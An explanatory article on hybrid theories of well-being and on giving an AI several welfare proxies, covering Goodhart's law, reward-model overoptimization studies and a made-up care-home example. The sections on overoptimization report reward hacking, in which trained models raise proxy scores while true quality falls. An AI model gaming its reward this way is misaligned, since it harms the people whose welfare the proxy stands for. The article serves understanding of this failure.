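# Hybrid theories of well-being and combining several welfare measures in an AI's objective

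## Measures of well-being and what optimization does to them

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. Money is good for what it buys, while pleasure or friendship may make a life better by itself. Philosophers disagree about which things are good in this second way. Their disagreement also matters to engineers, because an AI system needs a target in order to benefit people, and no instrument measures well-being directly. Hybrid theories, a philosophical response to this difficulty, hold that a life goes well when a person enjoys things that are worth enjoying. A design response is to give an AI several imperfect measures of welfare at once, so that exploiting any one of them is not worthwhile.

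### Three theories and what each would measure

Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) divided theories of well-being into three kinds, and overviews such as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still follow this division.

Hedonism is the view that the best life for someone is the happiest one. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank. Most people would not plug in for life. Hedonists reply that this reluctance comes from fear that the machine will break, duties to people outside, or attachment to the life one already has. In a variant that avoids these replies, one person lives a happy and accomplished life, while another, attached to a machine from birth, receives a recording of the same experiences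 with a little extra pleasure at the end. Hedonism ranks the second life higher, which many people find hard to believe.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. In Parfit's counterexample, a man injected once with an addictive drug wakes every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and he has a lifetime supply. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction has improved his life, since a strong desire met every day outweighs his mild regret at being an addict. Parfit proposes counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it. This resolves the drug case but not that of John Rawls's grass-counter, who knows that he could do important mathematics and still prefers, all things considered, to spend his life counting blades of grass.

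According to objective list theories, certain goods benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. These objective goods include knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty. One problem is that a person can be alienated from them. A committed hermit does not seem better off for having a house full of friends, and a thoroughly miserable life is hard to call a good one, however many of these goods it contains. Parfit ends by suggesting that hedonists and list theorists each mistook a necessary condition for a sufficient one, an idea that later hybrid theories develop.

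Each theory of well-being suggests a proxy, a measure that stands in for what someone cares about. For hedonism, the obvious proxy is reported mood. For desire theories, it is what people choose and ask for. For objective list theories, it is an index of goods, which in a care home might include hours of company, exercise, learning and contact with family. Any such proxy can misrepresent well-being in two ways. It may be inaccurate, as when a resident, to please the nurse, reports a better mood than she feels. It may also rest on a false theory. If hedonism is false, even a perfect measure of her mood would be a misleading measure of her well-being.

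### Optimization pressure and Goodhart failure

A rough proxy can work well as long as nothing optimizes for it. Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for options that score high. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n candidates, scores them all and keeps the top one. A larger n means more pressure. A Goodhart failure occurs when optimization raises the proxy's score while the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control.

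Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how this happens with a small example, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A world contains happiness and beauty, and its true value is the sum of the two. Resources are limited, and each further unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best achievable mix is about 3.3 units of each. An optimizer that can measure only happiness puts all its resources into happiness and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with 3 units of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it began with 2 of each. The general theorem is that, under such limits, maximizing a proxy drives every feature the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. Whether the world ends up worse than it started depends on how much of those features it had at the start.

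A proxy can fail for reasons other than leaving something out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail and adds that they all matter more as optimization becomes more powerful.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, then picking the highest score also picks a large error: the activity with the best mood reports is partly a good activity and partly one that the staff happened to try on a sunny day. No inexact measure escapes this. But the effect can be mild. When goal and error are both normally distributed and independent, the expected goal rises with the score in the proportion

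$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{goal})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{goal})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances, a plan that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. A higher score still predicts a better plan, so this kind of noise alone produces no Goodhart failure in the sense just defined. This changes when huge errors are more common than huge successes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

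In the extremal variant, optimization moves the system to a region where the usual relationship between the measure and well-being no longer holds. For example, residents who get more entertainment on an ordinary afternoon tend to be livelier, but those who get fourteen hours a day tend to have stopped getting out of bed. This happens either because the original measure was too simple and its flaws didn't show in the normal range, or because the extreme region really works differently.

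The causal variant occurs only when someone intervenes on the measure. For example, residents who are doing well smile in the weekly photographs, but coaching everyone to smile would not improve their well-being.

Adversarial failures involve a second agent with its own aims. For example, if an entertainment supplier knows that the home renews contracts for whatever raises reported mood, it can hand out sweets an hour before the survey. The second agent may use any of the other three mechanisms, so the damage is hard to predict from past data.

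### The rise-then-fall curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of a Goodhart failure in language models. A reward model is trained to predict human judgements, and developers then use its score to train another model. Finding out when that score stops tracking what people want would take an enormous number of fresh human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimized against a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

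The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. To measure pressure, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which expresses how far a system's outputs have moved from where they began; for best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The gain is proportional to d and the loss to d², so the net gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which the search moves outside the range of answers the reward model was trained on. They thought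 the models of 2022 were too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that the curve might not hold for stronger models.

Later experiments have found the same pattern with newer models and other methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on school mathematics problems, with several reward models. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found it when developers train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a story-writing model trained with an AI judge rose to 803 on a chess-style rating scale, based on a larger reference judge's verdicts, then fell to 501 as training continued. In the same study, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that simply answered, but they trained worse writers in seven of eight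 matched comparisons. This matters for choosing welfare measures, because a proxy's performance on ordinary options is a poor guide to how well it will perform when an AI optimizes for it.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that increases by only about 40 percent over this five-hundredfold range. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows the decline, but that the gains shrink with each round.

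True reward does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized, though. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran a large sweep of small simulated environments with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards, and true reward dropped after an initial rise in 19.3 percent of the experiments. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n, given some standard assumptions, true reward has at most one turning point, so it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of steady improvement: a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The effect of optimization depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the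 options that a search will turn up.

A proxy reward and the performance it stands for can diverge very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent between the fifteenth and forty-fifth training steps while its proxy reward rose. Of 320 test questions, the model ended up getting 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, contained more citations and sounded more lawyerly.

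None of these experiments measured anyone's welfare. Those in law and mathematics at least used answers that someone can check. Most of the others compare one model's score with another's, and Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work. The case for applying the findings to welfare therefore rests on the mechanisms, which do not depend on what the proxy stands for.

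### Three plans for a care home

A made-up example illustrates both the theories and the mechanisms. An AI assistant in a care home draws up plans for the residents and scores each plan from 0 to 10 on three proxies: mood, requests met, and goods. Plan A is ordinary good care. Plan B is sedating entertainment, which keeps residents content and asking for little except more of it. Plan C is a strict improvement programme of exercise, classes and compulsory company, which most residents dislike. The last column gives true welfare, which is assumed for the example and which the assistant cannot see.

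| Plan | Mood | Requests met | Goods | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary good care | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: sedating entertainment | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| C: strict improvement programme | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

An assistant that maximizes mood alone chooses B, for a welfare of 3 instead of a possible 6. One that maximizes goods alone chooses C, for a welfare of 4. One that maximizes requests alone also chooses B, which scores one point higher than the next option. In each case, searching more options lowers welfare. If the mood-maximizing assistant had considered only A and C, it would have chosen A. Once it also finds B, its score rises from 6 to 10 and the residents' welfare falls from 6 to 3, which is a small example of a Goodhart failure.

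Plan B is a crude experience machine, and Plan C is the hermit's house full of friends. Such matches are to be expected, because the philosophers' counterexamples describe lives that do very well by one theory's standard and badly by most people's judgement, and a system that maximizes the matching proxy searches for such lives.

The table also gives some grounds for optimism. Mood overrates B by seven points, but goods underrate it by one. Goods overrate C by six points, while mood and requests both underrate it. A plan that exploits one measure tends to score badly on another, so B and C would be less likely to score well with an assistant that had to take all three into account. However, Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that the use of several metrics follows similar dynamics. Neth grants that doing well on a whole set of proxies can help, but points out that the set may still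 miss a feature that nobody can measure. Whether several proxies together are harder to exploit than one depends on how the assistant combines the three scores, and on whether a longer search would find some Plan D that all three overrate.

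## Theories on which well-being is enjoying what is worth enjoying

Hybrid theories of well-being grew out of two objections. The objection to desire theories is that people can want worthless things, as the grass-counter does, and the objection to objective list theories is that people can be alienated from good things, as the hermit is. Revising either kind of theory to meet its own objection tends to expose it to the other.

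### Worthless wants and unwanted goods

Richard Kraut imagined a man whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. He spends his winters on this, hiring workers and a fleet of trucks to reach the ones on tall buildings. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, adds that the man gets no pleasure from it but has a very strong desire to knock the icicles down, which he satisfies. A simple desire theory implies that this benefits him, but Kraut thinks it does him no good.

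The icicle fanatic does nothing immoral and nothing that will harm him later, so the objection does not rely on either. A desire theorist can easily explain why riding a motorcycle drunk is a bad idea, since a crash would frustrate many of the rider's other desires, but the fanatic's interest in icicles does not have this problem. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only the desires that a person would keep if she were well informed and made no errors. However, the icicle fanatic seems to know everything he needs to know about icicles. If the desire theorist insists that a properly informed person would lose interest in them, she seems to assume that icicles do not deserve the interest, which is a claim about objective worth.

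An objective list theory handles the case by leaving icicles off the list, but it faces the objection from alienation. Peter Railton wrote that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage him in any way. *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2017) quotes this as the well-known form of the objection. Guy Fletcher's partial answer is that many of the usual goods, including friendship and happiness, consist partly of positive attitudes, so nobody can have them and be entirely indifferent. But a person can know a great deal without caring about knowledge, and she can be happy without valuing happiness. A desire theory avoids this objection because it holds that nothing benefits a person unless she wants it, though it still faces the problem of the icicles.

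Parfit traced the stalemate to a mistake about parts and wholes. Some hedonists argue that knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty would not be good for someone who neither enjoyed them nor cared whether they continued, and conclude that all the value must lie in the enjoyment. But this follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts have separately. A match will not light without oxygen, but the match still contributes to the flame. G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that a whole can be worth more or less than that sum, and philosophers call such a whole an organic unity. If knowledge and the enjoyment of it form an organic unity, both can contribute a great deal to its value even though neither is worth much alone.

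### Joint necessity

The strong form of hybrid theory is joint necessity. Woodard states it as a claim about any person S and any thing X. X is a constituent of S's well-being if two conditions hold, only if both hold, and because they hold:

- (a) S subjectively engages with X;
- (b) X is objectively good.

"Engages with" can mean enjoying, wanting, pursuing or loving, and theories of this kind differ mostly in which of these they use. The word "because" is as important as the two conditions, since a theory could identify the right benefits by coincidence, while joint necessity also explains why they are benefits.

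Hybrid and pluralist theories can look alike, since both mention enjoyment and goods such as knowledge. Woodard separates them by distinguishing the constituents of well-being, the things that make a life go better, from the explanatory factors, the conditions that explain why something is a constituent. A pluralist theory has several constituents, while a hybrid theory has several explanatory factors and may have only one constituent.

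Take a woman who knows a great deal of astronomy, which bores her, and who loves pulling the petals off daisies. A pluralist who lists knowledge and pleasure finds two benefits in her life. On the joint necessity view she has none so far, because she doesn't enjoy the astronomy and the daisies aren't worth the enjoyment. Suppose she then falls in love with astronomy. The pluralist counts her knowledge as one benefit and her new pleasure as another. The joint necessity theorist counts a single benefit, her enjoyment of astronomy, and gives two conditions that together explain why it is one. (Hybrid theorists do not all describe the benefit in this way. Some treat the enjoyment as the only constituent and the worth of its object as something that switches it on.)

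Because the second condition refers to objective goodness, a hybrid theorist still faces the list theorist's hardest questions, which are whether objective value exists and how anyone could find out what has it. Some theorists look for an answer in perfectionism, which grounds what is good for people in facts about human nature. Oh (2024), in *An Individual-Based Hybrid Well-Being Theory*, uses perfectionism to explain what the various goods have in common.

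### Enjoying, wanting, succeeding

Parfit only sketched a hybrid theory, in the closing paragraphs of his appendix. He suggested that what is good for someone might be to have objective goods such as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting just these things. Either half without the other would have "little or no value". This leaves open whether each half alone has a little value or none, which would be different theories. Parfit also moves between wanting and enjoying, perhaps because he thinks an experience is made pleasant by the person's wanting it while she has it.

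Robert Adams, in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), holds that well-being consists in enjoyment of the excellent. Shelly Kagan, in a 2009 article, holds that a person is well off if and only if her life contains objective goods and she takes pleasure in having them. Both recognise that it is hard to say what counts as enjoying a good. Adams describes a woman who swims the English Channel. She is cold, anxious and exhausted for most of the swim, but he counts it as something she enjoys if she savours the achievement afterwards. So the enjoyment and the good need not occur at the same time, though if several decades separated them, it would be strange to say that she enjoyed the good at all. Kagan also asks whether the good must cause the pleasure, and if so in what way. He is stricter than Parfit about the attitude required. In his view, a person who is reading poetry and wants to be reading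 it, but takes no pleasure in it, does not yet have what well-being requires.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives success the role that Adams and Kagan give enjoyment. He holds that the major determinant of well-being is success in worthwhile goals, which include projects, relationships, ambitions and commitments. It is not the only determinant, because biological needs also count. Raz argues that people pursue their goals because they believe them to be valuable, and that someone who is wrong about this gains nothing by succeeding. He also holds that a person doesn't gain just because her goal is realized, if this happens without her efforts.

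Kraut's theory, from the 1994 address that introduced the icicle fanatic, has three conditions. A person must love something, the thing must be worth loving, and she must stand in the right relation to it. "Loving" covers a range of attitudes that includes desire. By 2007 Kraut had changed his mind and held that satisfying desires has no part in explaining why anything is good for a person.

These theories can disagree about the same life. Suppose the Channel swimmer hated every hour in the water and never enjoyed looking back on it. Raz's theory implies that the swim made her better off if it was a worthwhile goal that she pursued wholeheartedly, whereas Adams's and Kagan's theories imply that it did not benefit her. Or suppose that a woman longs to create a beautiful garden, and a neighbour plants one for her while she is away. The creation of the garden adds nothing to her well-being on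 Raz's theory, because it is not her success. She does benefit on Kagan's theory once she enjoys the garden, provided that it counts as a good in her life.

Susan Wolf's formula, that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", often appears alongside these theories. It has the same structure, but it is about meaning in life, which Wolf takes to be one important part of a good life among others. She can therefore allow that an idle pleasure benefits someone without making their life more meaningful. A theorist who turns her formula into a complete account of well-being can't allow that such a pleasure is a benefit.

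### Pleasures and achievements on their own

Someone attracted to one of the theories that a hybrid combines will say that the hybrid requires too much, and that one condition is enough. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker raises this objection against both requirements, that a person enjoy something and that it be worth enjoying.

Hooker's case for pleasure concerns a man called Ajay, who has had some success in worthwhile pursuits. Someone introduces Ajay to a drink that he can savour every night before bed. Hooker thinks that Ajay is now slightly better off, and since nothing else has changed, a gain in achievement or friendship can't explain the difference. He also thinks that of two people with equally successful and equally worthwhile pursuits, the one with more pleasure has greater well-being. In a starker example, Woodard compares a life that contains many pleasures taken in worthless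 things, and nothing else of value, with a life that is the same except that it contains no pleasure. Most people would say that the first is at least somewhat better.

Raz anticipated cases like this. He imagines enjoying the sun on a beach or the sight of a pretty rose. He says these pleasures are real and valuable as pleasures, but they do not contribute to his well-being unless he is a beach bum or a flower lover, for whom they are part of a way of living. Hooker agrees that a rose means more to the flower lover. He even allows that no amount of passive pleasure may be worth choosing over a significant amount of some weightier good, but a small benefit is still a benefit. Raz's position is awkward because he grants that the pleasure has value, and it is hard to see who could benefit from that value other than the man enjoying the sun.

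Adams has a better reply, that the drink may already qualify as worth enjoying. He suggests that relatively little enjoyment is of things without excellence, because enjoying a physical pleasure is normally a way of enjoying healthy life, which is an excellence. Kagan explores the stronger claim that every sensory pleasure is a case of enjoying the goodness of one's own body. If either is right, Ajay enjoys something good each night, and the joint necessity theorist can agree that he is better off. But the reply does not cover some other pleasures, such as Woodard's example of the pleasure someone takes in counting grains of sand, which is not sensory. Also, the more things a theorist counts as good in order to accommodate harmless pleasures, the less the second condition rules out. An icicle fanatic who enjoyed the fresh air and the swing of the hammer would start to meet that condition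 too.

Alexander Sarch gives an example of achievement without enjoyment, which Hurka (2019) retells in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*. A man who cannot feel pleasure or pain because of a genetic fluke pursues and achieves many remarkable goals. Sarch thinks his life is better than it would be if he spent it watching paint dry, just as joylessly. This is a problem for Adams and Kagan, but much less of a problem for Raz, since the man has worthwhile goals and succeeds at them.

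Hurka adds a more realistic case that is harder to answer. Suppose Picasso paints, and Tiger Woods plays golf, only to make money. Either would count blades of grass instead if it paid better, but both lives are otherwise full of pleasure. Woods loves walking down green fairways in the sunshine, though he would love it just as much if he were there to count the grass. If unloved achievement is worth nothing, he is no better off as a great golfer than as an equally well-paid grass-counter. Hurka finds this hard to accept. Since neither man wants the activity for its own sake, the case also counts against theories based on wanting or loving. It also avoids a problem with Sarch's version, where the bleakness of a life without feeling makes it hard to judge what the achievements add.

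Hooker goes further, with the case of a woman who for years resents a relationship she did not choose, then comes to see that it was one of the most significant things in her life and that she had been better off than she realized. If she was right, Hooker argues, this was already true before she noticed, and would have been true had she died without noticing. Her distress during those years counts against the benefit but does not mean there was none. Raz concedes part of this. He requires a person to engage in her relationships wholeheartedly, but not to endorse them on reflection. He still excludes relationships that she resents.

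One reply to all of these cases is to deny the intuition. Hedonists also have to say that the joyless achiever gains nothing from his achievements, and few philosophers think this alone refutes hedonism. Woodard thinks the hybrid theorist's position is no less steady than the hedonist's, even though the hedonist never counts achievement as a benefit and the hybrid theorist sometimes does, because the hybrid theory treats both conditions as necessary. If that is right, the dispute depends on how much we should trust the original intuitions.

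Kagan replies by explaining the intuition away, distinguishing how well a person's life is going from how well off she is. A life that contains objective goods in which its owner takes no pleasure may be going fairly well even though she is not well off. On this account, people who admire the joyless achiever's life see that it is going fairly well and mistake this for her being well off. The distinction is natural in some cases, since a life can be impressive without being good for the person who lives it. But someone who shares Hooker's intuition can insist that it is about well-being, and there is no obvious test for which of the two an intuition concerns. The distinction also offers little help with Ajay, whose drink seems to make him better off without making his life more admirable.

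### Weaker ties between the two factors

A hybrid theorist does not have to defend joint necessity. Woodard argues that hybrid theories are distinguished by holism, meaning that each factor's contribution depends on the other. Joint necessity is the extreme case, in which a factor contributes nothing when the other is missing. In milder versions, enjoying something worthless still benefits a person, but less than enjoying something fine, and an achievement she does not love still benefits her, but less than one she loves. Woodard's encyclopedia entry *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes these as views on which each component amplifies the value of the other. They accommodate Ajay and the joyless achiever, and the well-being they assign to any particular life depends on the function that links the factors.

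The two factors need not be equally important. Hurka reads John Stuart Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures as a hybrid in which every pleasure has some value and reading poetry without pleasure has none, but pleasure in reading poetry is worth more than pleasure alone. A theorist could also reverse this, so that achievements have value by themselves and pleasure only adds to it.

Hybrid theories do not necessarily avoid alienation either. Chris Heathwood imagines rewarding a friend with a concert. She would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis, but a hybrid theorist thinks Davis's music is much worthier of enjoyment. If the theory gives worth enough weight, it implies that she would benefit more from the Davis concert, yet choosing that concert seems a strange way to do her a favour. Woodard replies that this objection counts against only some hybrid theories,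 since a theory can give her degree of enjoyment priority over the quality of the music.

In a 2010 article, Jennifer Hawkins proposes a theory that combines a person's informed preferences with her mood. Both factors belong to the person's own point of view, so the theory needs no objective goods. Hawkins first ranks the lives open to someone by how she would feel in them. Below some point on that scale, which Hawkins calls the limiting line for affect, the person feels so bad that her judgement can no longer be trusted. For example, she may be depressed enough to believe that everything in her life is worthless. Informed preferences take priority in ranking lives above the line, and mood takes priority below it.

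Parfit mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. On Hawkins's theory, Freud's preference settles whether this was better for him, unless the torment had impaired his judgement enough to put him below the theory's threshold. In that case, his preference loses its priority and relief matters more.

The line lets Hawkins respect two reasons for caring about a person's own perspective: she should have authority over what counts as a good life for her, and how her life feels to her matters. It also shows that factors can depend on each other without being jointly necessary, since here a person's mood determines how much weight her preferences receive. Hawkins solves the problem of people whose misery distorts what they want, but not the problem of worthless wants. As long as the icicle fanatic is in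 reasonable spirits and knows what he is doing, the theory implies that his winters go as well for him as he thinks they do.

### Is the attitude really a subjective element?

Adams, Kagan and the others present their theories as combining subjective and objective elements. Hurka argues that this description is wrong, and that correcting it removes much of the case for hybrid theories.

All these theorists agree that the enjoyment must be *of* the good thing, not merely a pleasure that occurs alongside it. The thing enjoyed must also be worthwhile, since delight in counting blades of grass adds nothing special. An attitude therefore cannot qualify just by being pleasant, or any pleasure would do. Hurka argues that it qualifies because it fits its object, as a positive attitude fits a positive value. But fittingness is not subjective. A woman's pleasure in a poem fits the poem whether or not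 she is glad to be someone who takes pleasure in poems.

Hurka supports this with examples of unpleasant attitudes. Compassion for someone in pain and shame at one's own malice are both painful, yet both are fitting responses to something bad. A hybrid theorist has to decide whether a fitting but painful attitude adds special value, as a fitting pleasure does. If it does, pleasantness was never relevant, and the theory combines two objective elements. If it does not, the theorist needs to explain why fittingness counts only when the attitude is pleasant, and Hurka finds no convincing explanation. He concludes that the most plausible hybrid theories assign value to the combination of a good or bad thing and a fitting attitude to it. He also holds that fitting attitudes are virtuous, and virtue was already a common item on objective lists.

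The second half of Hurka's argument concerns how much each element is worth alone. Theorists who found little value in the subjective half may have been thinking of the pleasures of chocolate or grass-counting, which are not the relevant kind. Aristotle presumably took pleasure in what he believed to be his knowledge of the laws of motion. He was mistaken about those laws, but his pleasure was still a fitting response to knowledge, and Hurka thinks it was significantly good even without the knowledge. Picasso's paintings suggest that the objective half can also be significantly good alone. If each element has substantial value by itself, a person who has only one is worse off simply because she lacks the other, and we need not suppose that the combination has any extra value. A pluralist who adds up separate goods could explain most of what hybrid theories were supposed to explain.

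The first half of this argument is less damaging to hybrid theories than the second. To answer the alienation objection, a theory must imply that nobody is well off while indifferent to everything in her life. A theory that requires enjoying the good implies this, whatever one calls the enjoyment. Hurka's preferred version is harder for a hybrid theorist to accept, because a person can respond fittingly to her life with grief and shame, and a theory that counts these responses as good for her no longer ensures that she likes anything about her life. Hurka accommodates ordinary pleasure by listing it as a separate good. The second half of the argument removes the reason for believing in a special whole at all, but it rests on judgements about particular cases, and Hurka allows that some hybrid theory may be true.

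### When either factor is enough

Steven Wall and David Sobel accept Hurka's point about theories like Kagan's but draw a different lesson from it. If loving the good is wholly objective, a real hybrid must also allow that some things benefit a person just because she favours them, even though nothing about them calls for favouring. Tastes are the clearest example. No flavour of ice cream deserves to be someone's favourite, yet a person is better off getting the one she likes. Wall and Sobel call such attitudes warrantless.

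In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) propose a general test on which a theory is subjective if it gives warrantless attitudes a role in grounding well-being, and otherwise is not. They call this the Revised Euthyphronic View, after Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The test matters because how we define subjective theories affects which theories the familiar arguments for and against them apply to. By this test, Adams and Kagan offer objective theories, which answer the alienation objection better than most other objective theories do.

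Wall and Sobel themselves defend what they call a robust hybrid theory, on which each factor can produce benefits without the other. A child whose parents make her practise the violin gains something from it even if she never comes to like it, and she gains more than she would from an equally unloved activity with no value. A person's warrantless likings also benefit her, at least where they do not conflict with objective values. When two options are equally good, or too different to compare, her preference may settle which is better for her. *Hybrid Goods* (Wall and Sobel 2024) describes how a single good can combine both kinds of value. Its examples include Rawls's grass-counter and friendship, whose value comes partly from what friendship is and partly from a person's warrantless fondness.

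Van Weelden defends a similar position, the disjunctive hybrid theory, on which something is basically good for a person if and only if she cares about it sufficiently and in the right way, or it has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes, or both. He divides objections to theories of well-being into those that say a theory lets in too much and those that say it leaves out too much. Requiring both conditions helps with the first kind of objection but makes the second kind worse. Van Weelden considers the second kind more serious, so he requires only that at least one condition be met.

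The drawback is that desires for worthless things can count again, because Van Weelden does not require the objects of desire to have any worth. He counts only desires that are stable, enduring and part of how a person sees herself. This rules out passing whims, but not obviously the desire of the icicle fanatic, who has organized his winters and his payroll around it. Van Weelden also finds no general principle for weighing the things a person cares about against the goods that do not depend on her attitudes, and leaves such comparisons to judgement in each case. When he extends the theory to what is bad for people, it implies that a single thing can be both good and bad for someone. A friendship that the person detests might be an example.

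It is also debatable whether the disjunctive theory is a hybrid in Woodard's sense. If a person's caring about an object and the object's worth each contribute a fixed amount regardless of the other, the theory is pluralist about what explains a benefit. Van Weelden accepts that it is pluralist but still calls it a hybrid, because he uses that term for any theory with both a subjective and an objective part.

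Wall and Sobel connect the factors more closely, but in whole lives rather than in single benefits. A life rich in knowledge, friendship and achievement can still be bad for the person living it if she suffers enough, and no amount of pleasure makes a completely pointless or debased life a good one. A life must be acceptable on both counts to be good for the person living it. Ajay's nightly drink therefore benefits him even though the pleasure is trivial, but a life containing only such drinks would not be good for him, however much he enjoyed them.

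## How much well-being a mixture of enjoyment and goods yields

Joint necessity determines when something benefits a person, but not by how much. Weaker hybrid theories determine even less until someone specifies how enjoyment and worth combine. To compare ways of combining them, let E be how much a person enjoys something and G how worthwhile it is. The numbers below are invented, but they help show commitments of each theory that are easy to miss in words.

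### Four functions and four lives

The sum, E + G, is the simplest pluralist theory. The product, E × G, and the minimum of E and G are both versions of joint necessity, since each is zero when either E or G is zero. Woodard sketches a fourth option, a toy theory in which enjoyment and worth each count for something alone, and each counts for more when there is more of the other. He draws graphs and gives no equation, but E + G + EG fits his description. This formula splits into a contribution from enjoyment, E(1 + G/2), and one from worth, G(1 + E/2).

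| Life | E | G | E + G | E × G | Minimum | E + G + EG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Lopsided | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Idle pleasure only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Joyless achievement | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only comparisons within a column mean anything, because the columns use different scales.

The sum of enjoyment and goods fits Hooker's judgements that Ajay is better off for his nightly drink and that an achievement benefits the achiever even if they don't enjoy it. But it ranks the balanced life last. The product and the minimum rank the balanced life first, but they assign no well-being to the one-sided lives. They therefore imply that the joyless achiever is no better off than someone with neither enjoyment nor achievement.

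If enjoyment in the lopsided life rises from 9 to 10, the product also rises from 9 to 10, but the minimum stays at 1. The minimum therefore implies that more pleasure adds nothing to the well-being of anyone whose enjoyment already exceeds G, which is hard to believe. The product has the opposite weakness of giving extra pleasure too much weight. With G still at 1, an enjoyment of 17 is enough for the lopsided life to score higher than the balanced one.

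The fourth function fits the most intuitions. It ranks the balanced life first and assigns the one-sided lives some well-being. However, once E exceeds 24, a life of idle pleasure alone scores higher than the balanced life. Woodard grants that such simple relationships may not be very plausible.

Three of the four functions also need an exchange rate between enjoyment and worth. If we measured enjoyment in units half the size, every E would double, and the rankings by the sum, the minimum and the fourth function could change. The product would double for every life, so its rankings would stay the same. It has a different units problem, since enjoyment multiplied by worth is neither enjoyment nor worth. Delaney (2018) notes this in *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being* but sets it aside. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, suggests choosing the units so that a rational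 person would be indifferent between one more unit of happiness and one more unit of success. To find that exchange rate, we would compare our intuitions about many such trades and look for the theory that best preserves them. Sarch adds that "rational" can't just mean "maximizing one's own welfare" here, or the proposal would be circular.

### Organic unities

Moore's main example of an organic unity is the appreciation of beauty. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison 2018) explains that Moore thought unseen beauty and pleasure without a beautiful object each have little value, but counted the enjoyment of beautiful things among the greatest goods. He also applied the idea to bad things. Pain and wickedness are both bad, but Moore thought a situation in which a wicked person is punished is less bad than one in which that person escapes punishment.

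The extra value of a whole is its total value minus the value each part has alone. For the balanced life in the table, the extra value is zero under the sum. It is 16 under the product, where it makes up the life's entire value, and 24 − 4 − 4 = 16 under the fourth function.

These figures show what is wrong with the hedonist's subtraction argument, which Parfit rejected. According to this argument, all the value must lie in the enjoyment because none is left without it. If the product theory is true, removing the enjoyment from the balanced life reduces its value from 16 to 0, so the hedonist credits enjoyment with all 16 units. But removing the worth also reduces the value from 16 to 0, so an objective list theorist could credit worth with all 16 by the same reasoning, and the two would together have credited 32 units to a life that contains 16.

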